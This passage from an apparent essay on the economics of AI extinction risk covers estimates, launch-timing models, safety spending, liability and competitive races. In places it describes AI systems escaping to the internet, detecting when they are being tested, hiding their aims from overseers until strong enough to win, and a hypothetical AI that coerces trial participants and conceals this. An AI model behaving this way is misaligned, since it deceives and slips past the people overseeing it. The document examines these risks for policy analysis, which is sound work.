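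Benthall argues that if someone could eventually design such a virus without AI, then AI only lets it happen sooner, and the world should be investing in public health whatever happens with AI. As for machines that try to dominate humanity, he points out that people are diverse and resilient, and that they could sabotage the supplies of energy and components AI depends on.

He is right that the last step of the chain needs evidence from outside computer science. Better vaccines and disease surveillance would also lower the risk regardless of who or what made the virus. But bringing the date forward can matter a great deal. If AI makes a lethal virus possible ten years sooner, the world has ten fewer years to prepare. Unlike a single hazard, a hostile superintelligence could also try a virus, see how people responded and then try something else. It would have every reason to protect its power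 supply before anyone knew there was a conflict.

Benthall's argument most weakens high estimates that infer human extinction directly from the possibility of an AI takeover. Someone who accepts it might lower the last probability in the chain from 0.3 to 0.05, which would reduce the estimated risk from 4.8% to 0.8%. Lowering the estimate to one in a million would require far more confidence than human resilience alone can justify.

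### What people estimate

Many people state an overall probability without working through the steps. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. According to Smith, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, once said 10% instead of his usual 25%, while OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, once said about 2% and later only that the risk was "big enough to take seriously". Growiec and Prettner, by contrast, include Altman among the executives who have mentioned 10 to 25%.

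The 5% risk in the imaginary launch was the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers run by AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute also collected forecasts in a 2022 tournament, where it asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events) to debate their estimates.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
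| Hubinger (September 2026) | More than 10% | AI could kill all humans | Within ten years |
| Amodei (reported March 2026) | 25%, once 10% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Altman (reported March 2026) | About 2%, later withdrawn for words | Human extinction from AI | Not stated |
| AI researchers, median (2023) | 5% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Not stated |
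| AI experts, median (2022) | 3% | Human extinction from AI | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median (2022) | 0.38% | Human extinction from AI | 2100 |

These figures cover different outcomes. Amodei's includes disasters that people survive, and the researchers' includes a future in which humans survive but are disempowered. If that future accounted for half of the researchers' 5%, their figure for extinction would be 2.5%.

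The estimates also depend on how likely anyone is to build the dangerous system, whereas the p in a decision about launching is the risk if the launch goes ahead. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, whether or not anyone launches a superintelligence in that time. If there were a 50% chance of a launch in those years, and AI could cause extinction in no other way, his figure would imply that a launch carries a risk of more than 20%. A forecaster who expects governments to ban superintelligence could give a very low probability of extinction while believing that a launch would almost certainly kill everyone.

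Small changes in a question's wording can change researchers' estimates. In AI Impacts' survey, the median estimate was 5% when researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10% among those asked how likely humans' inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Many respondents presumably had no settled estimate and produced one when asked.

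It is also hard to know whose estimates to trust. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to work at AI companies, and Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as those companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but Smith thinks the companies' founders are sincere in their fears. Superforecasters have less at stake and a better record, but that record comes from questions that resolve within a few years. They also made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026. Averaging all the figures would not help, because the average would have no clear meaning.

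### Deciding without a reliable probability

A developer who is uncertain about p can still use expected value. Suppose the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. For a single launch, the overall chance of extinction is the average of the two, about 10%. The developer should compare that figure with the cutoff, rather than a middle figure such as 1% chosen because it looks moderate. Whenever a high risk remains a serious possibility, it contributes most of the average.

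A decision may also be clear without an exact value of p. If p is between 1.7% and 10.8%, as in the table of steps, the whole range is above Growiec and Prettner's main cutoff of 0.28% and below the 61% cutoff that follows from Bostrom's usual assumptions. Anyone who accepts either cutoff can then decide. Someone who uses Jones's cutoff of 4.9% for faster growth alone needs a more exact value, because that cutoff falls inside the range.

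A developer might hope to escape the difficulty by producing an argument that the risk is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why this is harder than it looks in a 2010 paper prompted by fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. An argument that an event is very improbable could itself contain a mistake. If f is the chance that it does, the overall risk is

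(1 − f) × (risk if the argument is sound) + f × (risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is about one in 2,000, or 500 times what the developer claimed. To get the risk below one in 100,000, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to less than one in 5,500. Rechecking the calculation more carefully wouldn't be enough if the flaw might be in an assumption.

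Anthropic's tests show how easily a valid safety argument can rest on a false premise. The test machines had an internet connection, and Anthropic did not find out for months. During that time, someone could have argued that the tests were no danger to outsiders because the machines were offline.

The formula can also lower the estimated risk. If an argument implies a 50% risk, but there is an even chance that the argument is flawed and the true risk is 1%, the overall estimate falls to about 25%. Doubt about an argument moves the estimate toward what one would believe without it. This weakens claims of both near-certain safety and near-certain doom, but the formula doesn't determine what the fallback estimate should be.

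The economist Martin Weitzman thought that extreme possibilities could overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In a 2009 paper on climate change, he proved that under certain conditions the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite, so people should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid it, however unlikely it is. He called this result the dismal theorem.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a one-half chance that consumption falls to half its present level, a one-quarter chance that it falls to a quarter, a one-eighth chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on forever. With a utility curvature of 2, each outcome is about twice as bad as the one before but only half as likely, so each adds roughly the same amount to the expected loss, and the sum has no limit. This would be true even if the whole gamble had only a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

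The theorem assumes that the probability of terrible outcomes falls slowly as they get worse, and that the losses grow without limit. The second assumption is doubtful, because there may be a limit to how much people can lose. Jones's ceiling on well-being is a different limit, on how much they can gain from getting richer. On his scale, life today scores 6 and death scores 0. If nothing can score below death, the expected loss in the example is 2.75 points, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss would hardly matter.

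The basic comparison scores extinction as zero, so the loss is limited and p still matters. Outcomes worse than death would need scores below zero, and counting future generations could make the loss so large that the cutoff falls to about 0.01%, as in the earlier example. Even when the loss is limited, then, the acceptable risk may be too low for anyone to show that a launch meets it.

Another response is to rely as little as possible on probabilities and apply the precautionary principle, which comes in several versions. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This seems sensible, but it is too weak to settle whether to launch, because a defender of building can argue that delay is not cost-effective when it means losing the benefits. A stronger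 version forbids an activity until its proponents show that it is safe, which would rule out launching any untrustworthy system capable of causing extinction.

The main objection to the strong version, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that precautions have dangers of their own. A ban on a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Applied consistently, a rule against doing anything that might lead to disaster forbids both launching a superintelligence, because it could kill everyone, and refusing to launch one, because it could have prevented a pandemic.

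The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by limiting when the principle applies. He says people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing anything else. He also counts only realistic dangers, so the principle doesn't require people to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

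Launching superintelligence arguably meets the first and third conditions. The second is much more plausible for a healthy person in a rich country than for someone dying of a disease that AI might cure. Waiting also leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. If those are realistic threats to human survival, launching and waiting may have the same worst outcome, in which case Gardiner's rule doesn't favor either. The choice would then depend on which makes extinction more likely, and that depends on how much safer a launch could become during the wait.

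## Whether waiting or spending on safety is worth the cost

Hardly anyone in this dispute wants either to launch superintelligence today or to give it up for ever. Bostrom thinks a high risk can be worth taking, but often finds that some delay is better still. He also notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The dispute is largely about how long to wait and what to do in the meantime.

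A launch can therefore meet a risk cutoff and still be a mistake. A 50% extinction risk is far below Bostrom's 97% cutoff for launching now rather than never. But if two more years of research would reduce the risk to 10%, launching now would be reckless by his own standards.

### Bostrom's timing rule

Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the extinction risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Meanwhile, people keep dying at the current rate of 2.5% a year (m₀) instead of the 0.07% (m₁) that would follow a successful launch.

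Waiting makes sense as long as it gains more years of life than it loses. When the risk is 20%, research lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points a year, which adds 29.5 years to the average person's life expectancy. Living through the year of waiting adds one more. But she has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life, which lowers her life expectancy by 28 years. She should wait, because the gain of 30.5 years is slightly larger than the loss.

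Let p be the current risk and r the continuous rate at which it falls, which is 0.105 when the risk drops by 10% a year. The gain and the loss balance when

r × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With 10% progress a year, p* is 18.6%. If the initial risk p₀ is higher than that, the best time to wait is

t = ln(p₀ / p*) / r

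An initial risk of 20% justifies a wait of about eight months, and a risk of 50% justifies a wait of 9.4 years. The eight-month wait makes little difference, adding less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The 9.4-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

The same formulas give these waits for other rates of progress:

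| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53.7% | None | None |
| 5% | 31.8% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The case for launching early is stronger when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly, and the longest waits are justified when progress is in between. If research barely lowers the risk, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. If it lowers the risk very quickly, a year or two is enough to achieve most of the reduction.

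Disturbingly, the rule permits a more dangerous launch when safety research can achieve less. In the slow case, with 2% progress, the rule implies that people should launch immediately at a risk of 50%. Anyone who finds this absurd probably objects to counting only the life expectancy of people now alive, since the rule follows directly from that choice.

Bostrom's other assumptions change the waits only modestly. With 10% progress and an initial risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 11, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to less than 7 years. Adding his usual curvature of 0.26, which makes people more reluctant to gamble, lengthens it to about 8.5 years.

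### Pausing just before the launch

Safety research may speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally a long period with little improvement.

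Suppose a newly finished system carries a 40% risk, and research lowers that risk at a rate of 90% a year for three months, 50% a year for the next year and 10% a year after that. The risk falls to about 22% after three months and 11% after fifteen. People should wait throughout those fifteen months, because with progress of 50% a year it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 3.4%. When progress slows to 10% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 18.6%. The risk is already below that, so they should launch at once. If progress had been 10% a year from the start, they would have waited more than seven years and launched at the higher risk of 18.6%.

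This is why Bostrom would hurry to build the system and then pause before deploying it. In several of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the productive period sooner.

But his model assumes that the AI is dangerous only at launch. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a system can do harm while its makers are still studying it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of each step to a stronger model from the danger of having a capable model in use, which grows every month. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it makes people safer only if researchers learn enough in the extra time to offset the added danger. Knowledge gained early also protects every later stage, whereas a late pause can't prevent an earlier disaster.

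Bostrom also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by giving equal weight to seven possible risks, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and each time it has fallen by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the safety work, one pass would lower their average estimate to about 20%, while one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is to let the test results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

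Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are much less useful if a dangerous system can recognise that it is being tested. If the four types with a risk of 50% or more always passed, a pass would leave the average estimate at about 51%, no lower than before. Tests also help only if developers are willing to postpone a profitable launch when the results are bad.

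### Humanity's survival and individual lives

Damon Binder proposed a simpler timing model in 2021, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own. It considers only whether humanity survives. People should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows, in proportional terms, faster than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is b, they should launch when the AI risk falls to

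p* = b / (b + r)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and 10% safety progress, p* is just under 1%. An AI risk that starts at 20% then justifies a wait of about 29 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's rule. One that starts at 50% justifies nearly 38 years.

Binder's formula is almost the same as Bostrom's. Replacing Binder's 0.1%, the chance that humanity goes extinct in a given year, with 2.5%, the chance that a person dies in a given year, gives nearly Bostrom's answer. So two people who agree about the danger of AI and the pace of research can still disagree by decades about when to launch. A ruler who thought mainly of his own survival would launch much sooner than someone who thought of humanity's.

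Tom Houlden studied the timing of AI-driven growth by extending Jones's first model, which has a yearly extinction risk. He assumed consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI and by 30% with it. He then tested whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helped only if the returns to wealth diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In the cases where the pause didn't help, delaying growth lost more value than the extra safety added.

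Houlden also looked for the best length of pause and at first found that many settings justified none. In August 2025, he added a correction saying that his code had looked for a local optimum instead of a global one. Such a search can settle on no pause because a short pause is worse, and miss a long pause that is better than either. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases, so the original table is poor evidence against pausing.

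### Learning before adopting

A delay can also be useful because people learn during it, even if the technology gets no safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a technology whose dangers become clearer over time and find that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. According to the abstract of the published version, faster growth can even call for slower adoption if the damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity. Jones describes their result as showing that delay can be best when the costs are irreversible.

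The earlier example, in which success scores 200 and the alternative 100, shows why. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry no extinction risk or a 60% risk, and a year of research would reveal which. Launching now has an expected score of 0.7 × 200 = 140. If the developer waits and launches the system only if it is safe, the expected score is 150, or 148 if the delay lowers the score by two points. The research is valuable because it could change the decision, so it would be worth nothing to a developer who intended to launch regardless of the result.

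Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may discover a technology's harms only by using it. Faster adoption then generally reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if people can later stop using the technology. This is a good reason to release today's systems to the public, since people learn from the systems' failures and can repair most of the damage. It doesn't support launching a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the result.

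### How much to spend

Governments already have to decide how much to pay for safety. Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion and save about 5,000 lives a year, or $1.2 million a life. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so airbags are well worth the cost.

Jones applies the same reasoning to AI in his 2025 paper on safety spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. If the danger comes within the next two decades, he thinks spending about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. He gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

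Jones supports this with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the disease, which reduced GDP by nearly 4%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high, so a similar effort might be reasonable. He admits that the pandemic was relatively short and that little suggests 4% was the right amount. Also, people who stayed at home knew they were less likely to catch the virus, but nobody knows how much extinction risk another billion dollars of AI research would remove.

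To allow for this, Jones builds a model in which spending can remove only part of the risk, with diminishing returns. In the baseline, the extinction risk is 1% and comes after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. These are some of his results:

| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
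| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-sized population | 29.5% |

As with waiting, the best amount to spend is highest when safety work is moderately effective. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

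These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting figure of $100,000. In the baseline, Americans would spend about $134,000 each over ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is about $40 million for each expected life saved, four times what he says a life is worth. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the consumption people would give up.

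Counting the cost of spending in all ten years has the same effect in Jones's formula as dividing the risk by ten. His answers for risks of 0.5% and 1% then apply to risks of 5% and 10%. The best amount to spend is zero at a 1% risk, but still 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. The claim that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP then holds only if risks are higher than the 0–2% he assumes or the spending is more effective.

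Spending may well be more effective than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley's package would remove roughly twenty times as much risk per dollar as the first dollars spent in Jones's baseline, though most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics. If the best AI safety projects are close to that effective, they are worth funding even if the risk is only 1%.

### What developers spend now

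In the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic doesn't disclose what it spends on safety research and calls the returns unclear, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company has said separately that safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, Anthropic was spending about $700 million a year on computing for safety. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, roughly 400 times as much. The comparison leaves out salaries and spending by other companies and governments, but the omitted spending would have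 to be enormous to close the gap.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes two more ambitious targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligence over the next four years. Bengio and others have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. On the same rough estimate, a third of Anthropic's computing would cost about $4 billion a year. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would therefore mean building a far larger field, which would need trained researchers and good ideas as well as money.

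Returns from spending more computing power on safety may also diminish quickly. Gan assumes that a laboratory learns half of what it knows about safety without dedicated computing, for instance by watching its models in use. Doubling the share of computing spent on safety from 5% to 10% then speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A developer could still learn twice as much by taking twice as long.

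Gan's two papers let readers compare spending with waiting in one scenario. The scenario relies on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development goes ahead at full speed for 18 months. Shifting computing from customers to safety, with the most early on, lowers the chance to 51% without any delay. A laboratory that first uses all its computing for safety and then resumes development can lower it to 8%, but customers get no service for the first two years. These figures are estimates of the chance of losing control, which people might survive.

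### What is known about safety progress

All these calculations depend on how quickly research makes AI safer. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much danger the research removes. In his scenario, he assumes that a year's pause would lower the chance of losing control from 75% to 40%. This rate is only a judgment, and a fall of nearly half in a year is much faster than the 10% in Bostrom's example.

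A regulator can keep two popular promises at once only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough. The first is to cap the danger at about 1% a month, and the second is to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final system is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months the regulator has. If research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

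There are reasons to expect both faster and slower progress. Gan reports that Amodei thinks researchers can do much more safety work with current models than with older ones. Many of the incidents of 2026 also began because developers had set up test environments badly, which is easy to fix. However, Anthropic's prospectus describes a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments, because a model may detect when the company is testing it. A model that misbehaves less often in tests may have become safer or better at detecting tests.

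Uncertainty about how quickly research lowers the risk favours waiting if the initial risk is high. Suppose the risk is 50% and research is equally likely to lower it by 2% or by 50% a year. Under Bostrom's basic assumptions, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting three years reduces the average only slightly, to about 690, if progress turns out to be slow, but raises it to about 1,220 if progress is fast.

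But waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from the system that people eventually launch. If developers use the three years to make the system much more capable, it may be more dangerous at the end than at the beginning, no matter how much safety research they do.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could make matters worse. Work might move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. A ban with an exemption for national security could shift AI into secret military projects. If people pause too early and nothing bad happens, they may refuse to pause again when it matters.

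Some of these dangers are reasons to design a pause well. A state can hide a research idea more easily than a large data centre, so Bostrom suggests that two countries with equally advanced AI could suspend their biggest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the machines were idle. The risk of stopping too early has to be weighed against the value of learning about safety early, since that knowledge protects every later system.

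Another worry is that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so development leaps ahead when the pause ends. Gan shows how a laboratory could use the extra computing power for safety instead. In his scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. But the laboratory would have to resist using all its computing power to go faster, so a limit on the pace of development would have to continue after the pause.

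A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a little longer, while the old and sick die. One remedy is to agree in advance on the evidence that would end the pause, though he doubts anyone could write the criteria precisely enough.

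Enforcing a pause might require a powerful state apparatus, which could lead to tyranny. In the worked example, a launch with a 10% extinction risk is worth 180, and a pause that cut the risk to 5% would raise that to 190, ignoring any value lost through delay. If a permanent tyranny is worth 20, the pause is still worthwhile unless it raises the chance of tyranny by more than about 5.6 percentage points. If a pause would make AI only slightly safer, a much smaller increase in the chance of tyranny would outweigh the benefit.

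Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the current lead at only a few months, so the pause could be very short. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

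## What builders gain from a risk that everyone bears

The economists' planner counts everyone's gains and losses, but in practice a few companies decide whether to launch, and they would keep much of the gain while others bore most of the loss. A company can therefore profit from a launch the planner would refuse, even if the company judges the risk correctly and nobody there wishes humanity harm.

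### The company's own cutoff

Suppose a launch carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction, which is lower than any of the forecasts above. About 340 million people live in the United States, so the risk amounts to 34,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million per statistical life, they cost $340 billion, not counting people abroad or later generations.

Anthropic's listing in November, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest in history, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If everyone died, the owners of a company that size would lose only that $1.5 trillion, because shareholders aren't liable for a company's debts beyond what they invested. A 1-in-10,000 chance of that loss costs them $150 million, less than a two-thousandth of the cost in American lives.

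A planner might approve this launch too, since most of the planners' cutoffs are well above 1 in 10,000. The conflict appears at higher risks. The owners' cutoff comes from the same formula, 1 − A/V, but V is now the company's market value if the launch succeeds and A is its market value if it holds back. If those values are $2 trillion and $1.5 trillion, owners who care only about money gain from any launch with a risk below 25%. If holding back would let a rival take the company's customers and reduce its value to $500 billion, the owners' cutoff rises to 75%. Competition makes the company willing to take a bigger risk without making the launch any better for the world.

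The people who run the company would die too, but a low risk of this does little to deter them. If an executive values their life at $10 million, a 1-in-10,000 chance of death is equivalent to losing $1,000. A 10% chance is equivalent to losing $1 million, which would make many employees reconsider. A very rich founder would probably value their life at much more, but may also hope to live much longer. Smith points out that someone indifferent to the rest of the world might accept a 25% chance of dying within a decade in exchange for a 25% chance of living forever, since they would otherwise die in a few decades. He doubts that this is the founders' main motive, and thinks most of them do care about humanity.

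Caring about humanity may not be enough to keep people from using dangerous AI. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. She believes such systems have bad aims and are gradually taking power from people, and this bothers her. But her own case adds almost nothing to the danger, so she saves the $9,900. If a million clients do the same, they may together cause a disaster that each of them would have paid to prevent. The disaster may also come decades after the decisions that caused it, and people usually care less about strangers in the future than about themselves today. Customers are therefore unlikely to stop a company if its owners won't.

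### Why liability cannot put a price on extinction

Governments often deal with harm to outsiders by making whoever causes it pay. A factory that has to compensate its neighbours for smoke has a reason to fit a filter. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, should do the same for AI. He thinks companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so governments should charge them for the danger and let them find the cheapest way to reduce it. If AI also benefits people who don't pay for it, governments can reward developers with grants or prizes and still make them pay for the risk.

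After an extinction, no one would be left to sue. Damages would stop deterring a company well before that point. A million deaths, at $10 million each, would cost $10 trillion, several times what the company in the example is worth. As Weil explains in Noema, once damages exceed everything a company owns, it has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm. Insurance doesn't help, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim for extinction and so has no reason to include the risk in the premium.

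Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong, while they still exist and can pay. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial, tricks and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so the company owes them $10 million. The jury might also find that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. The company would then owe each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation.

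American law doesn't currently work this way. Victims generally have to prove that the developer was careless, and *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* explains that courts wouldn't consider a developer careless merely for choosing to build the system. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil therefore wants legislatures to change the rules on punitive damages and to impose strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for more dangerous systems. A developer that couldn't get affordable insurance for a system or raise the money to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy it.

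Amodei's position is weaker. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Under a rule based on reasonable care, a developer would not be liable if it took every known precaution with a system that nobody yet knows how to make safe. That may be the most important case for untrustworthy AI.

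Weil admits that his scheme would work badly if dangerous launches rarely led to a smaller accident first. If only one in ten did, the company in his example could expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the damages by ten. He also admits that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. A superintelligence that hid its aims until it was strong enough to win might give no warning.

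Extinction would also cost far more than the $1 trillion in his example. American lives alone would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion, so a 0.2% risk of extinction would require $6.8 trillion in damages. A company worth $1.5 trillion couldn't pay for a risk above about 1 in 2,300. For larger risks, punitive damages would leave the same gap as ordinary damages, and requiring companies to insure against them would amount to a ban. A ban may be the right policy for such risks, but legislators would then have to defend it as one instead of relying on companies to weigh the price.

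### The argument that someone worse will build it

Many people who build AI while fearing it argue that a company should be judged by how much its own choice changes the total risk, which they would not claim is acceptable. Suppose humanity faces a 30% risk of extinction if a careful company stays out of the field and a 27% risk if it takes part. A 27% risk is still appalling, but the company would save an expected 240 million lives by taking part.

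This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the careful company finishing first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", as trying to make good practices spread rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that after a few have done so, those firms almost always take more interest in that practice. If he is right, Anthropic can lower the risk from systems it doesn't build.

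The argument holds only if rivals would build something at least as dangerous without the company, and if the company prevents their launch or makes it safer. In the earlier example, the careful laboratory's system carried a 10% extinction risk and its rival's carried 15%. If both launch and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 23.5%, which is higher than the 15% risk if only the rival launches.

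A careful company that takes part must also not speed up the others too much. Suppose the rival would have moved more slowly without a strong competitor, and safety research would have lowered its 15% risk by a tenth each year. After four years the risk would have been just under 10%, so a careful company that made the rival build four years sooner would have made nobody safer. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. thezvi replies that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei also says the strategy works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully.

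No outsider can easily check these conditions, and the company has an interest in believing that it meets them. Several developers may each be convinced that they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find this out in time.

### When every builder reasons alike

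The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies would divide a prize of 200 equally if they both waited for better safety research or both raced. If only one raced, it would get 150 and the other 50. The extinction risk is 2% if both wait, 10% if one races and 15% if both do. These are one company's expected scores:

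| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 98 | 45 |
| Company races | 135 | 85 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival can reason the same way, so both race and each scores 85 instead of the 98 it would have scored if both had waited. Each is right that the other would have raced anyway. But in this case, the "someone worse" who makes the race look inevitable is another company using the same excuse.

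A higher extinction risk can remove the incentive to race against a rival that waits. Suppose the risk is 40% if one company races and 50% if both do. Racing against a rival that waits now scores 90, less than the 98 from waiting together. If the rival races, waiting still scores less than racing, 30 against 50. So a company would wait if it expected its rival to wait, and race otherwise. Leaders who believe the risk is that high need reliable proof that the others have stopped, such as inspections of their computers, more than the threat of fines. Fines matter more for leaders who think the risk is small.

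An agreement between American companies might not be enough, because China could move ahead while they waited. Basu still sees no reason to go at full speed, even without a global agreement. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no one else had them, and that countries showed restraint once others had the bomb. This is some reason to fear a monopoly on powerful AI, but it is a poor guide to systems that may escape their makers' control. Although a second country's bombs can deter the first from using its own, a second untrustworthy superintelligence would be another system that might kill everyone.

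Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, fear of China could justify refusing to wait alone for five years, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a delay of a few months.

### What restraint cost in 2026

Companies interested only in private gain would hold back when they had little to lose or when it helped their business, while companies sincerely trying to lower the total risk should sometimes also give up part of a valuable lead. Their conduct in 2026 gives some support to both explanations of their motives.

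OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. It therefore lost less than a month of training. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

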